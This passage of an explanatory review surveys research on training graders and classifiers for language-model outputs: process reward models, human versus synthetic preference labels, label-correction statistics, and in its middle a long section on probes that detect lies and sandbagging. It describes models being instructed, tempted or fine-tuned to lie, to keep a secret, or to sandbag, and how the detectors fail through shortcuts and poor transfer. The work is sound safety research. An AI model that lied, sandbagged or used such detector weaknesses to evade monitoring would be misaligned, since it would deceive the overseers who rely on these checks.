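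Leaving a model's responses out of the training data usually changed accuracy in judging that model's responses by less than one percentage point. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, 100,000 training examples worked as well as a million. The main tests covered only English questions with verifiable answers. The method would not transfer directly to essays or advice, which have no single reference answer.

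### Graders for each step of a solution

Checking only the final answer means accepting solutions that reach the right result through faulty reasoning. Process reward models are meant to catch these faults by scoring every step, whereas outcome reward models score only the whole solution. The errors used to train process reward models are usually natural, since they come from models' own attempts at problems, so the main choice is who or what labels the steps.

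People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used collection of solutions to mathematics problems. *StepWiser* (2025) describes this much annotation as generally infeasible for larger and harder collections. A common automatic alternative estimates the labels by completing the solution many times:

1. Cut a model's solution off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model finish the solution from there, for example eight times.
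3. Compare the final answers with the known one. If any is right, label the step correct. If all are wrong, label it incorrect.

Developers often need to find only the first wrong step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM finds it with binary search. The method tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first error, and so on. A 16-step solution therefore needs four tests instead of up to 16.

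The method can mislabel steps because it measures whether a model can still reach the right answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct. If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time, even from a correct step, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight attempts will fail and the method will label the correct step as wrong. The opposite error occurs when a model repairs an earlier mistake. If it does so 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts will succeed and the mistaken step will count as correct.

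Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, compared the three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The labels from completions and from a model judge covered the same 860,000 solutions, so only the labels differed between these two sets. The human labels came from PRM800K, which has fewer solutions and different ones.

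The table gives results on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Each score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. The problem sets range from school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiad level.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
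|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The grader trained on completions was the best on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic above. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, compared with 97.1% for the grader trained on the model judge's labels. It had apparently learned to treat difficult but correct steps as errors. The human labels covered only problems from MATH, yet the grader trained on them also did best on the two harder sets.

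### A test that reversed the ranking

Zhang and colleagues also ran a more common test, best-of-8, in which a model writes eight solutions to each problem and the grader picks one. The score is the share of picks with the right final answer. The order reversed on this test, with labels from completions scoring 65.9%, labels from the model judge 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. All three did worse than taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%.

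The differences are small, but the team had a plausible explanation for the reversal. Best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so a grader that rejects such solutions can score lower. A grader trained on completion labels learns to predict the final answer, which is what best-of-8 rewards. A developer who used only best-of-8 would have chosen the grader that was worst at finding errors.

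Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the completions and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the grader trained on the rest was much better at finding errors than one trained on completion labels for all the solutions, and about as good as one trained on the judge's labels for all of them. The two methods make different mistakes, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right than a label from either alone.

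The team's final 7-billion-parameter grader used this filter and averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 obtained with PRM800K. Large numbers of carefully filtered automatic labels can outperform a smaller set of human labels when the errors are real. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 with only a prompt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, still calls reliable step labels the central challenge for process reward models.

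### Human, synthetic and mixed preferences

Even if human and synthetic preferences have different weaknesses, mixing them did not clearly improve on human labels alone in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They combined their constructed pairs with HelpSteer2 in five proportions. After one round of training, the judges scored between 83.3 and 85.8 on RewardBench, with no clear pattern, while human labels alone gave 85.6.

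Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found that mixing human and synthetic labels can help if training weights some examples more than others. They trained small reward models on 45,000 pairs with preferences from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on 110,000 similar pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, or on both. All the answers were real model outputs, and only the Gemini labels were synthetic. With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the best results, followed by the mixture and then the Gemini labels alone.

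The team then used a separate, carefully labelled target set to adjust the weight of each training example, raising it if training on the example improved predictions on the target set and lowering it if training made them worse. With these weights, training on the mixture worked better than training on the human labels alone. However, the method had the extra help of thousands of labelled pairs in the target sets.

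Human preferences from one group can also be poor predictors of another group's. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on 155,000 Arena preferences and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Its loss was 0.663, only slightly better than the 0.693 a model gets by giving both answers equal odds. Weighting the same examples reduced the loss to 0.557. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests where users want different things from an answer. Even the best model chose the right answer from a set of candidates only 49.27% of the time. A single label for the "better" answer, whether from a person or a model, doesn't record these differences between users.

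Price changes the comparison considerably. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal amounts on human and synthetic preferences. They trained models to write answers, not to judge them, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges. They estimated that a human label cost $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness example about one cent. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Each synthetic pair contained two ordinary attempts by the same model, and a second model chose the better one.

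Synthetic preferences made models at least as helpful as human preferences did at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars. Human preferences kept improving the models as spending rose, and at $13,000 the best human dataset overtook the synthetic data's best result for two of the three models. Human data never overtook synthetic data for summarisation. Mixing the two did not help with summarisation either. With one model, mixtures produced summaries that beat a reference 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 72% for synthetic data alone and 59% for human data alone.

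A language model decided which answers won, and it may share some preferences with the model that labelled the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues checked its choices against those of two team members on 50 comparisons per task. Its choices matched each person's 66% to 78% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the model was a much worse judge than a person.

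Some developers now look for free sources of human preferences. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on the feedback in users' ordinary conversations with chatbots, and reports results comparable to or better than those of conventional reward models. Others use different sources for different tasks. *RightDiff* (2026) uses professional annotators' preferences for general requests and multilingual questions, but includes code pairs made by inserting bugs into working programs. These pairs no longer contain giveaways, such as comments that mention the error, that would reveal which program is worse.

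## Probes and lie detectors trained on staged misbehaviour

Some answers are bad because the model misbehaved, for example by lying or sandbagging. A lie is a statement that the model believes is false. Unlike a hallucination, it may be about something that outside evidence cannot settle, such as the model's own aims. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Developers have few natural examples of either behaviour, so they usually train detectors on misbehaviour they have staged.

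### How a probe works

Many of these detectors are probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its words. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

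Each h is an activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b but leaves the language model unchanged. Developers often average the scores of a reply's tokens to judge the whole reply. They then choose a cut-off, for example one that flags 1% of ordinary chat replies.

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) says that a probe takes almost no compute to run and can be trained on tens to hundreds of labelled examples. Google DeepMind already uses probes to look for misuse of its Gemini models. While developing them, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

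The activations for a reply also depend on the prompt that came before it. A probe that reads only these activations can therefore detect an instruction to lie, even if the reply contains no lie.

### Staging a lie

Developers stage lies in four main ways:

1. They tell the model to lie.
2. They give it a reason to lie without telling it to. A prompt might warn a model that its developers will delete it if it plays chess too well.
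3. They insert a lie from a person or another model, as if the model under test had written it, and record the activations as the model processes the words.
4. They train a copy of the model to lie, often about a secret.

Text is on-policy if the model under test wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. A lie that the model writes on instruction is on-policy but still synthetic. Tempting the model to lie without instructing it to gives semi-natural examples, since the model may or may not lie.

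A false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, so researchers usually also ask the same question in a neutral setting to check whether the model can answer it correctly. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and dishonest replies, uses this check. In the part that *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses, a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answers correctly.

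### Apollo's probes and Liars' Bench

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published two influential probes in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo trained them. For the first, Apollo gave a model an instruction to be honest or dishonest, followed by a scientific fact. The same facts followed both instructions, so the "dishonest" examples contained no lie and differed from the honest ones only in the instruction. Apollo trained the second probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

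Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the cut-off using the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected the cut-off, the catch rate on role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

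Results were worse on Liars' Bench, where Apollo's type of probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many settings. But Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute question some of the labels. One setting puts models under pressure by framing a multiple-choice question as part of a harmful request, and treats a wrong answer as a possible lie. When the team had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers.

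Another problem is that models trained to lie may not actually be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state a secret in their private reasoning and deny it in their visible answers. Some assume that the user is a woman and choose French word endings accordingly, but claim not to know the user's gender.

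Apollo's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 85% on lies that models told because of a prompt, but only 52% on the trained models. The accuracy of a probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" fell from 81% to 65%. A language model that read the trained models' private reasoning scored 82%, but the team had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

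Part of the drop for Apollo's probe came from a badly placed cut-off, since its AUC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. The kind of lie also mattered, because Apollo's probe still did no better than guessing when the team prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender instead of training it to. The follow-up probe scored 85% on the prompted version, which suggests that the training caused its later drop.

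### Instructions as a shortcut

von Klinski and colleagues tested whether such probes detect falsehood or the circumstances in which their training examples arose. They asked three language models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 replies, and the researchers count the role-played falsehoods as lies because they contradict what the ordinary assistant says.

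A probe could do well on these replies just by recognising the role-play prompt, so in a second test the team put the true and the false reply after the same role-play prompt. In a third test, only the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction. If the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the probe had to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

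| Training examples | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Only the wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instructed lies, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat (true and false replies to the same prompt) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
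| Simple statements plus ordered wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes trained on opposing instructions did worse than chance when both replies followed the same prompt. The prompts in DolusChat and in the set of simple statements do not reveal which reply is false, and the scores of probes trained on them hardly changed. But all of the first five probes scored below 0.5 on the third test, so they tended to rate a wrong answer that followed instructions as more truthful than a right answer that did not.

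The last row is the team's own probe. Each of its extra examples instructs the model to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, then supplies either the right or the wrong answer, labelled by whether it is true. A probe that tracked obedience instead of truth would therefore mislabel these examples. Every example is synthetic and off-policy, and the subjects are simple, such as the locations of cities and the Spanish words for things. DolusChat's 129,776 replies are more elaborate, yet the probe trained on them scored 0.032 on the third test. Removing the construction artefact evidently mattered more than realism or quantity.

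The perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, because the team designed the training set to remove this shortcut. The role-play results are better evidence, since the training set contained no role-play. Other shortcuts probably remain. On a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the team's three tests for specific shortcuts, including the one with formatting instructions. However, its AUC was only 0.171 when both replies followed the same role-play prompt.

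### The model's own text and other text

In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) examined how the source of the training text affected probes for eight behaviours. The effect varied greatly by behaviour. According to Checkervarty's summary, it was largest for behaviours that depend on the intent behind a reply rather than its wording. Kirch and colleagues expect deception and sandbagging probes trained only on off-policy text to fail in real monitoring. But changing the subject matter did more damage than changing the source, and it hurt deception probes most. Activations reflect a text's subject and format as well as any dishonesty, which may be why a probe trained on only one subject relies on features that are missing from others.

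Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their probes flag suspicious replies for careful review, so false alarms waste reviewers' time. Each DolusChat prompt gives the model some facts, one of them sensitive. People or stronger models wrote a truthful reply and a deceptive one to each prompt in advance. For an on-policy version, the team had the model under test write both replies.

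A probe trained on the ready-made replies did badly on the model's own replies. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies when it was set to catch a high share of lies. With a 70-billion-parameter model, training on the model's own replies and testing on ready-made ones was nearly as harmful. The training text had to match the text the probe would judge. The model's own replies were not better training text in themselves, since training and testing on ready-made replies gave the fewest false alarms.

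Probes also raised more false alarms when they were trained on a different subject from the one they were tested on. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat and measured the share of honest replies it flagged. For Llama models, probes trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest replies, those trained on MASK (a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure) flagged 3.7%, and those trained on simple facts flagged 14%. For Qwen models, probes trained on DolusChat flagged 1.9%, and those trained on MASK flagged between 43% and 67%.

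Even the on-policy lies in this study came from models following instructions. The team also collected a small number of deceptive replies from models that had not been told to deceive, and measured how often a probe scored the deceptive reply above the truthful reply to the same prompt. Probes almost always did so for instructed lies, but were at or near chance for uninstructed ones, even after training on the model's own text.

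Some of that failure may come from the labels. In one example, an AI system should tell a religious leader that explosives had passed through its checks. The reply labelled deceptive does tell him. It also boasts about the system's safety record, but so does the truthful reply. The probe gave both replies a score of 0.09.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer from instructed lies to uninstructed ones. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% on these replies, compared with 93.4% for a probe trained on the same kind of reply. The scenarios alone don't seem to have revealed which replies would be deceptive, because a probe that used only the end of the prompt scored 53%.

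Instructed lies were less useful for finer distinctions. A probe trained on them to classify replies as honest, fabricated or omitting information identified only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the uninstructed omissions. A probe trained on uninstructed lies correctly identified at least 92% of each type of instructed lie. This favours training on semi-natural examples, although the study covers one model, and another language model labelled the uninstructed replies.

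### Anthropic's test of a model's own lies

If off-policy text were the main reason that lie detectors generalise poorly, training on a model's own lies should help. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this idea with whole language models fine-tuned as detectors instead of probes.

The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled replies from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some settings, a model contradicted its own beliefs to protect a client's reputation or to please the user. In others, it pretended to be bad at a task. In one, models learned from examples that a star marked the correct answer, and then saw a question with the star on a wrong answer. A model counted as lying about its reasoning if it chose the starred answer and gave another reason for its choice.

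To label the replies, the researchers first asked for the model's belief in a neutral setting, then checked whether its replies under pressure contradicted that belief. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answers, which changed about a quarter of the labels. The researchers still did not fully trust the resulting labels. In a small check, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all the flattery examples but only 70% of the false-reasoning examples.

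Gemma 3 models then learned to answer whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples from half of the types of lie. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the other half, barely better than the same model without this training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mixture of datasets closed the gap between the two halves.

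Detectors transferred to new kinds of deception that were superficially similar to their training examples. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make ASCII art also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

The study does not include a matched detector trained only on off-policy lies, so on-policy examples may have helped somewhat, but they clearly did not solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons. A model may not know why it gave an answer, and so cannot learn to report the cause. Some supposed lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with the user when unsure. A role-play prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a contradiction between two settings is not a lie. The last two would make some labels wrong, and better training text would not correct them.

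A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Some transcripts contain an explicit instruction to lie, which makes them easy for any capable model that reads the whole conversation.

### Coverage and difficulty

Anthropic's result suggests that examples of one kind of lie are of little help in detecting another. Checkervarty measured this sort of transfer for three other things a probe might monitor: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Each target had four to six test sets, each with a different kind of conversation. For instruction-following, the test sets include needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document, and replies that answer an earlier question again.

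To compare how quickly probes learn, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUC after n training examples:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k)

The AUC starts near L and levels off at U, and k controls how steeply it rises. The AUC reaches half of its eventual gain, U − L, when the number of examples, n, equals m. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

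Three further measures help explain the difference. R is m for a mixed training set divided by m for a set containing only the kind of conversation under test. R is about 1 if all kinds are interchangeable and about equal to the number of kinds if none helps with any other. G is the share of the mixed set's gain that remains after removing the kind under test from that set. T is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

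| Median for generated examples | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, training only on the kind under test | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| R | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| G | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| T | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| U, training only on the kind under test | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

A probe needed about the same number of examples to learn one kind of conversation, whatever the target. Instruction-following needed more examples in total because learning one kind of conversation did not teach the probe the others. Checkervarty estimates that this accounts for 79% of the difference in m between instruction-following and the other two targets.

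This does not remove the worry about easy negatives, because "difficulty" in the study's title refers to how many examples a probe needs to learn one kind of conversation, not to how closely the bad examples resemble good ones. The values of U support the worry. With examples from the same sources as the test sets, U was 0.99 or 1.00 for all three targets. With generated examples of the same kind, it was between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more of them did not close the gap. Prompts that a language model wrote after reading samples from a test set's source raised U by up to 0.23 while barely changing m.

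The near-perfect scores may make the probes look better than they are, because the test sets are partly artificial too. In one, every bad reply is a standard refusal of a harmless question, and a probe can easily learn to recognise such refusals from examples made the same way.

Checkervarty also offers a rough rule for planning a training set that covers K kinds:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction-following, K is 6. With examples from the test sets' own sources, T was 0.59, so the rule gives an R of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule is less reliable with generated examples, where it gives an R of 3.0 but the measured median across test sets was 6.3.

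None of the three targets is deception, but the poor transfer in Anthropic's study suggests that lies are more like instruction-following than like high-stakes situations. If so, developers would need examples of every kind of lie they want to catch. A few dozen of each might be enough for the kinds they can stage, but the rule doesn't help with kinds nobody has thought to include.

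## Using a small set of real labels to test and correct a classifier

A few hundred labelled outputs are often too few to train a classifier from scratch, as they were for wrong-variable bugs. But developers can use them to test how well a classifier handles real errors and to correct an error rate measured with the classifier.

### What a synthetic test can miss

In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that a classifier trained on synthetic data will also work on real data under one main condition. The synthetic data must cover everything in the real data, and nothing common in the real data may be too rare in the synthetic data. The proof also assumes that the same output would get the same label in both datasets.

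In the simplest case, no error is more than C times as common among real errors as among synthetic ones, so the share of real errors the classifier misses is at most C times the share of synthetic errors it misses. In the opening section's invented example, faulty inferences made up 60% of the real errors and none of the synthetic ones. No value of C is large enough, so even a perfect score on the synthetic test guarantees very little. If the developers had made faulty inferences 6% of their synthetic errors, C could have been 10, and a miss rate of 2% on synthetic errors would have guaranteed at most 20% on real ones. The synthetic inferences would also have to resemble the real ones, because the condition applies to individual outputs, not just broad types.

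When synthetic data leave out some kinds of real data, a flexible enough type of model includes classifiers that are almost perfect on the synthetic data and almost completely wrong on the missing kinds. Odunlami and colleagues guarantee performance on real data only by assuming that the classifier cannot change its answer abruptly between similar inputs, and that real inputs lie close to synthetic ones.

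They built a classifier of this kind to show that the problem can occur in practice. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, captioned them with a model, and used four image generators to produce 32,200 counterparts from the captions. They then trained a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic test images but 99.25% of real ones, so a developer with only synthetic test images would have approved it.

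The team also trained 90 ordinary models on synthetic images alone, and those that made fewer errors on synthetic images tended to make fewer on real ones. For the generator where this relationship was strongest, synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in real error. A synthetic test can therefore help rank ordinary image classifiers, even though it does not give their real error rates.

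Text classifiers sometimes fail badly without any sabotage, as the coherence scorers trained on shuffled articles did on translations. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found a milder gap between synthetic and human-written training data. They trained Llama-2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a general test, synthetic examples worked almost as well as the original human-written ones. On a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, the original examples usually helped more or did less harm. Only one of six settings clearly showed the expected pattern, in which synthetic training improves the general score but makes models rely more on shared words.

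A real test set has to include outputs that the classifier passed as well as those it flagged. Developers who label only flagged outputs can measure the classifier's precision but not its catch rate. In the invented example, about 45% of flagged outputs are bad, compared with 6.9% of unflagged ones, so developers would have to read about 14 unflagged outputs to find one missed error.

### Correcting a measured error rate

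Developers often use a classifier to estimate what share of a model's outputs are bad. The share it flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors:

flagged rate = catch rate × bad rate + false alarm rate × (1 − bad rate)

Solving for the bad rate gives

bad rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

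The invented classifier flags 8.15% of all outputs and has a false alarm rate of 5%. With its real catch rate of 36.5%, the formula gives 0.0315/0.315, or 10%, which is the true bad rate. With the catch rate of 88% from the synthetic test, it gives 0.0315/0.83, or 3.8%, so reporting the uncorrected 8.15% would have been more accurate.

They would have to estimate the real catch rate from labelled errors, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 50 labelled errors, the standard error is √(0.365 × 0.635/50), or 6.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 23% to 50%. With those two values, the formula gives bad rates of 17% and 7%. With 200 labelled errors, the range for the bad rate narrows to between 8% and 13%.

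These ranges treat the false alarm rate as known exactly. Suppose the 50 errors came from a random sample of 500 outputs, so that the false alarm rate rests on the other 450. Its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7%, which on its own would put the bad rate anywhere between 15% and 4%. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − B)² × a(1 − a)/g + B² × c(1 − c)/b] / (c − a)²

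Here F is the flagged rate among n unlabelled outputs, B is the bad rate, a is the false alarm rate and c is the catch rate. The labelled set contains g good outputs and b bad ones. If n is very large, the 95% interval for the invented classifier is about 3% to 17%.

The developers could instead ignore the classifier and count the bad outputs in their random sample. Finding 50 in 500 gives an interval of 7.4% to 12.6%, which is much narrower. Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which the correction is more precise than counting. To meet it, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be at least 85% accurate when half the outputs are bad, and about 93% accurate when a tenth are. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) met their condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

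The correction is more useful when the labels are old. If an update doubles the bad rate to 20%, the invented classifier will flag 11.3% of outputs, and the formula will give 0.063/0.315, or 20%, without any new labels. The share of bad outputs among the old labels would still be 10%. The labelled set also doesn't need the same share of bad outputs as ordinary use, so developers can choose how many good and bad outputs to label. In this example, the best split is about four good outputs for every bad one. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to divide the remaining labelling budget.

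### Error rates borrowed from another model

The correction works after an update only if the catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they differed between the models being compared. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known solutions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The difference between its catch rate and false alarm rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

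Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The correction made a wrong conclusion worse, and the interval did not reveal the problem. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

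Both results occur because the formula divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. When the catch rate is only slightly higher, that difference is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the numerator. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on a corrected comparison. Taking the catch rate from synthetic errors carries the same risk, because that rate also comes from a different set of outputs.

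### Prediction-powered inference

If developers can label a random sample of the outputs they want to assess, they do not need to assume that old error rates still hold. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many classifier scores with a few human labels:

bad rate = flagged rate among unlabelled outputs + (bad rate − flagged rate among labelled outputs)

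Suppose people find 55 bad outputs in a random sample of 500 (11%), and the classifier flags 45 of the 500 (9%). The classifier's rate is 2 percentage points too low on this sample. If it flags 8.15% of the outputs outside the sample, adding 2 points gives an estimate that 10.15% of those outputs are bad.

This version always gives the classifier's scores full weight, even if they are mostly noise. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight, λ:

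bad rate = bad rate among labelled outputs + λ × (flagged rate among unlabelled outputs − flagged rate among labelled outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 is the same as counting the labels. The best value for the invented classifier is about 0.38, which gives an estimate of 10.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, with 500 random labels and a very large number of unlabelled outputs, 10% of them bad. It uses the paper's formulas and the one above for the correction.

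| Method | Invented classifier (36.5% catch rate, 5% false alarm rate) | Better classifier (90% catch rate, 2% false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the labels | ±2.6 | ±2.6 |
| Correction formula | ±7.1 | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 | ±1.5 |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |

With the invented classifier, the original method is less precise than counting, and PPI++ improves precision only as much as about 70 extra labels would. With the better classifier, PPI++ makes 500 labels as informative as about 1,800.

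The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the classifier's scores and the human labels. With enough unlabelled outputs, PPI++ multiplies the variance of an estimate made by counting the human labels alone by 1 − ρ². In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The invented classifier's ρ² is 0.12 and the better one's is 0.72. Arawjo's software does not calculate results from fewer than 15 human labels.

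Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real preferences from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged between 414 and 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and the methods could use human votes on only a tenth of these comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the correction formula. A standard interval calculated from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added no precision.

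### Corrections for model judges in practice

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that combined synthetic training with this kind of correction. It trained small judges to evaluate systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Half of the bad training answers belonged to other passages, and a language model wrote the other half to contradict the right passage. *ARES* then used prediction-powered inference with at least about 150 human labels to correct the judges' scores. On real answers with human labels, the estimated hallucination rates were within 2.5 percentage points of the true ones. *ARES* also used the human labels to choose when to stop training each judge, so the judges may have looked slightly better on those labels than on new outputs.

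Researchers have since applied the method widely to language model judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes a fixed sampling plan, and extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

Many researchers still run significance tests directly on a judge's scores after checking that the judge agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, Arawjo's simulations showed that the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A judge can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one system, and with enough scores even a slight bias will produce a statistically significant difference.

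Prediction-powered inference can also be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. Lee and colleagues also show that the method becomes biased if the labelled sample's bad rate differs from that of the outputs being assessed. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better suited to a fresh random sample. For an older labelled set, the correction formula is the better choice, provided the classifier's error rates have not changed.

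### How many labels to buy for training

Developers who want to both test and train on real labels need separate sets, because a classifier will score misleadingly well on examples it was trained on. Two studies of related tasks give a rough idea of how many labels are worth buying.

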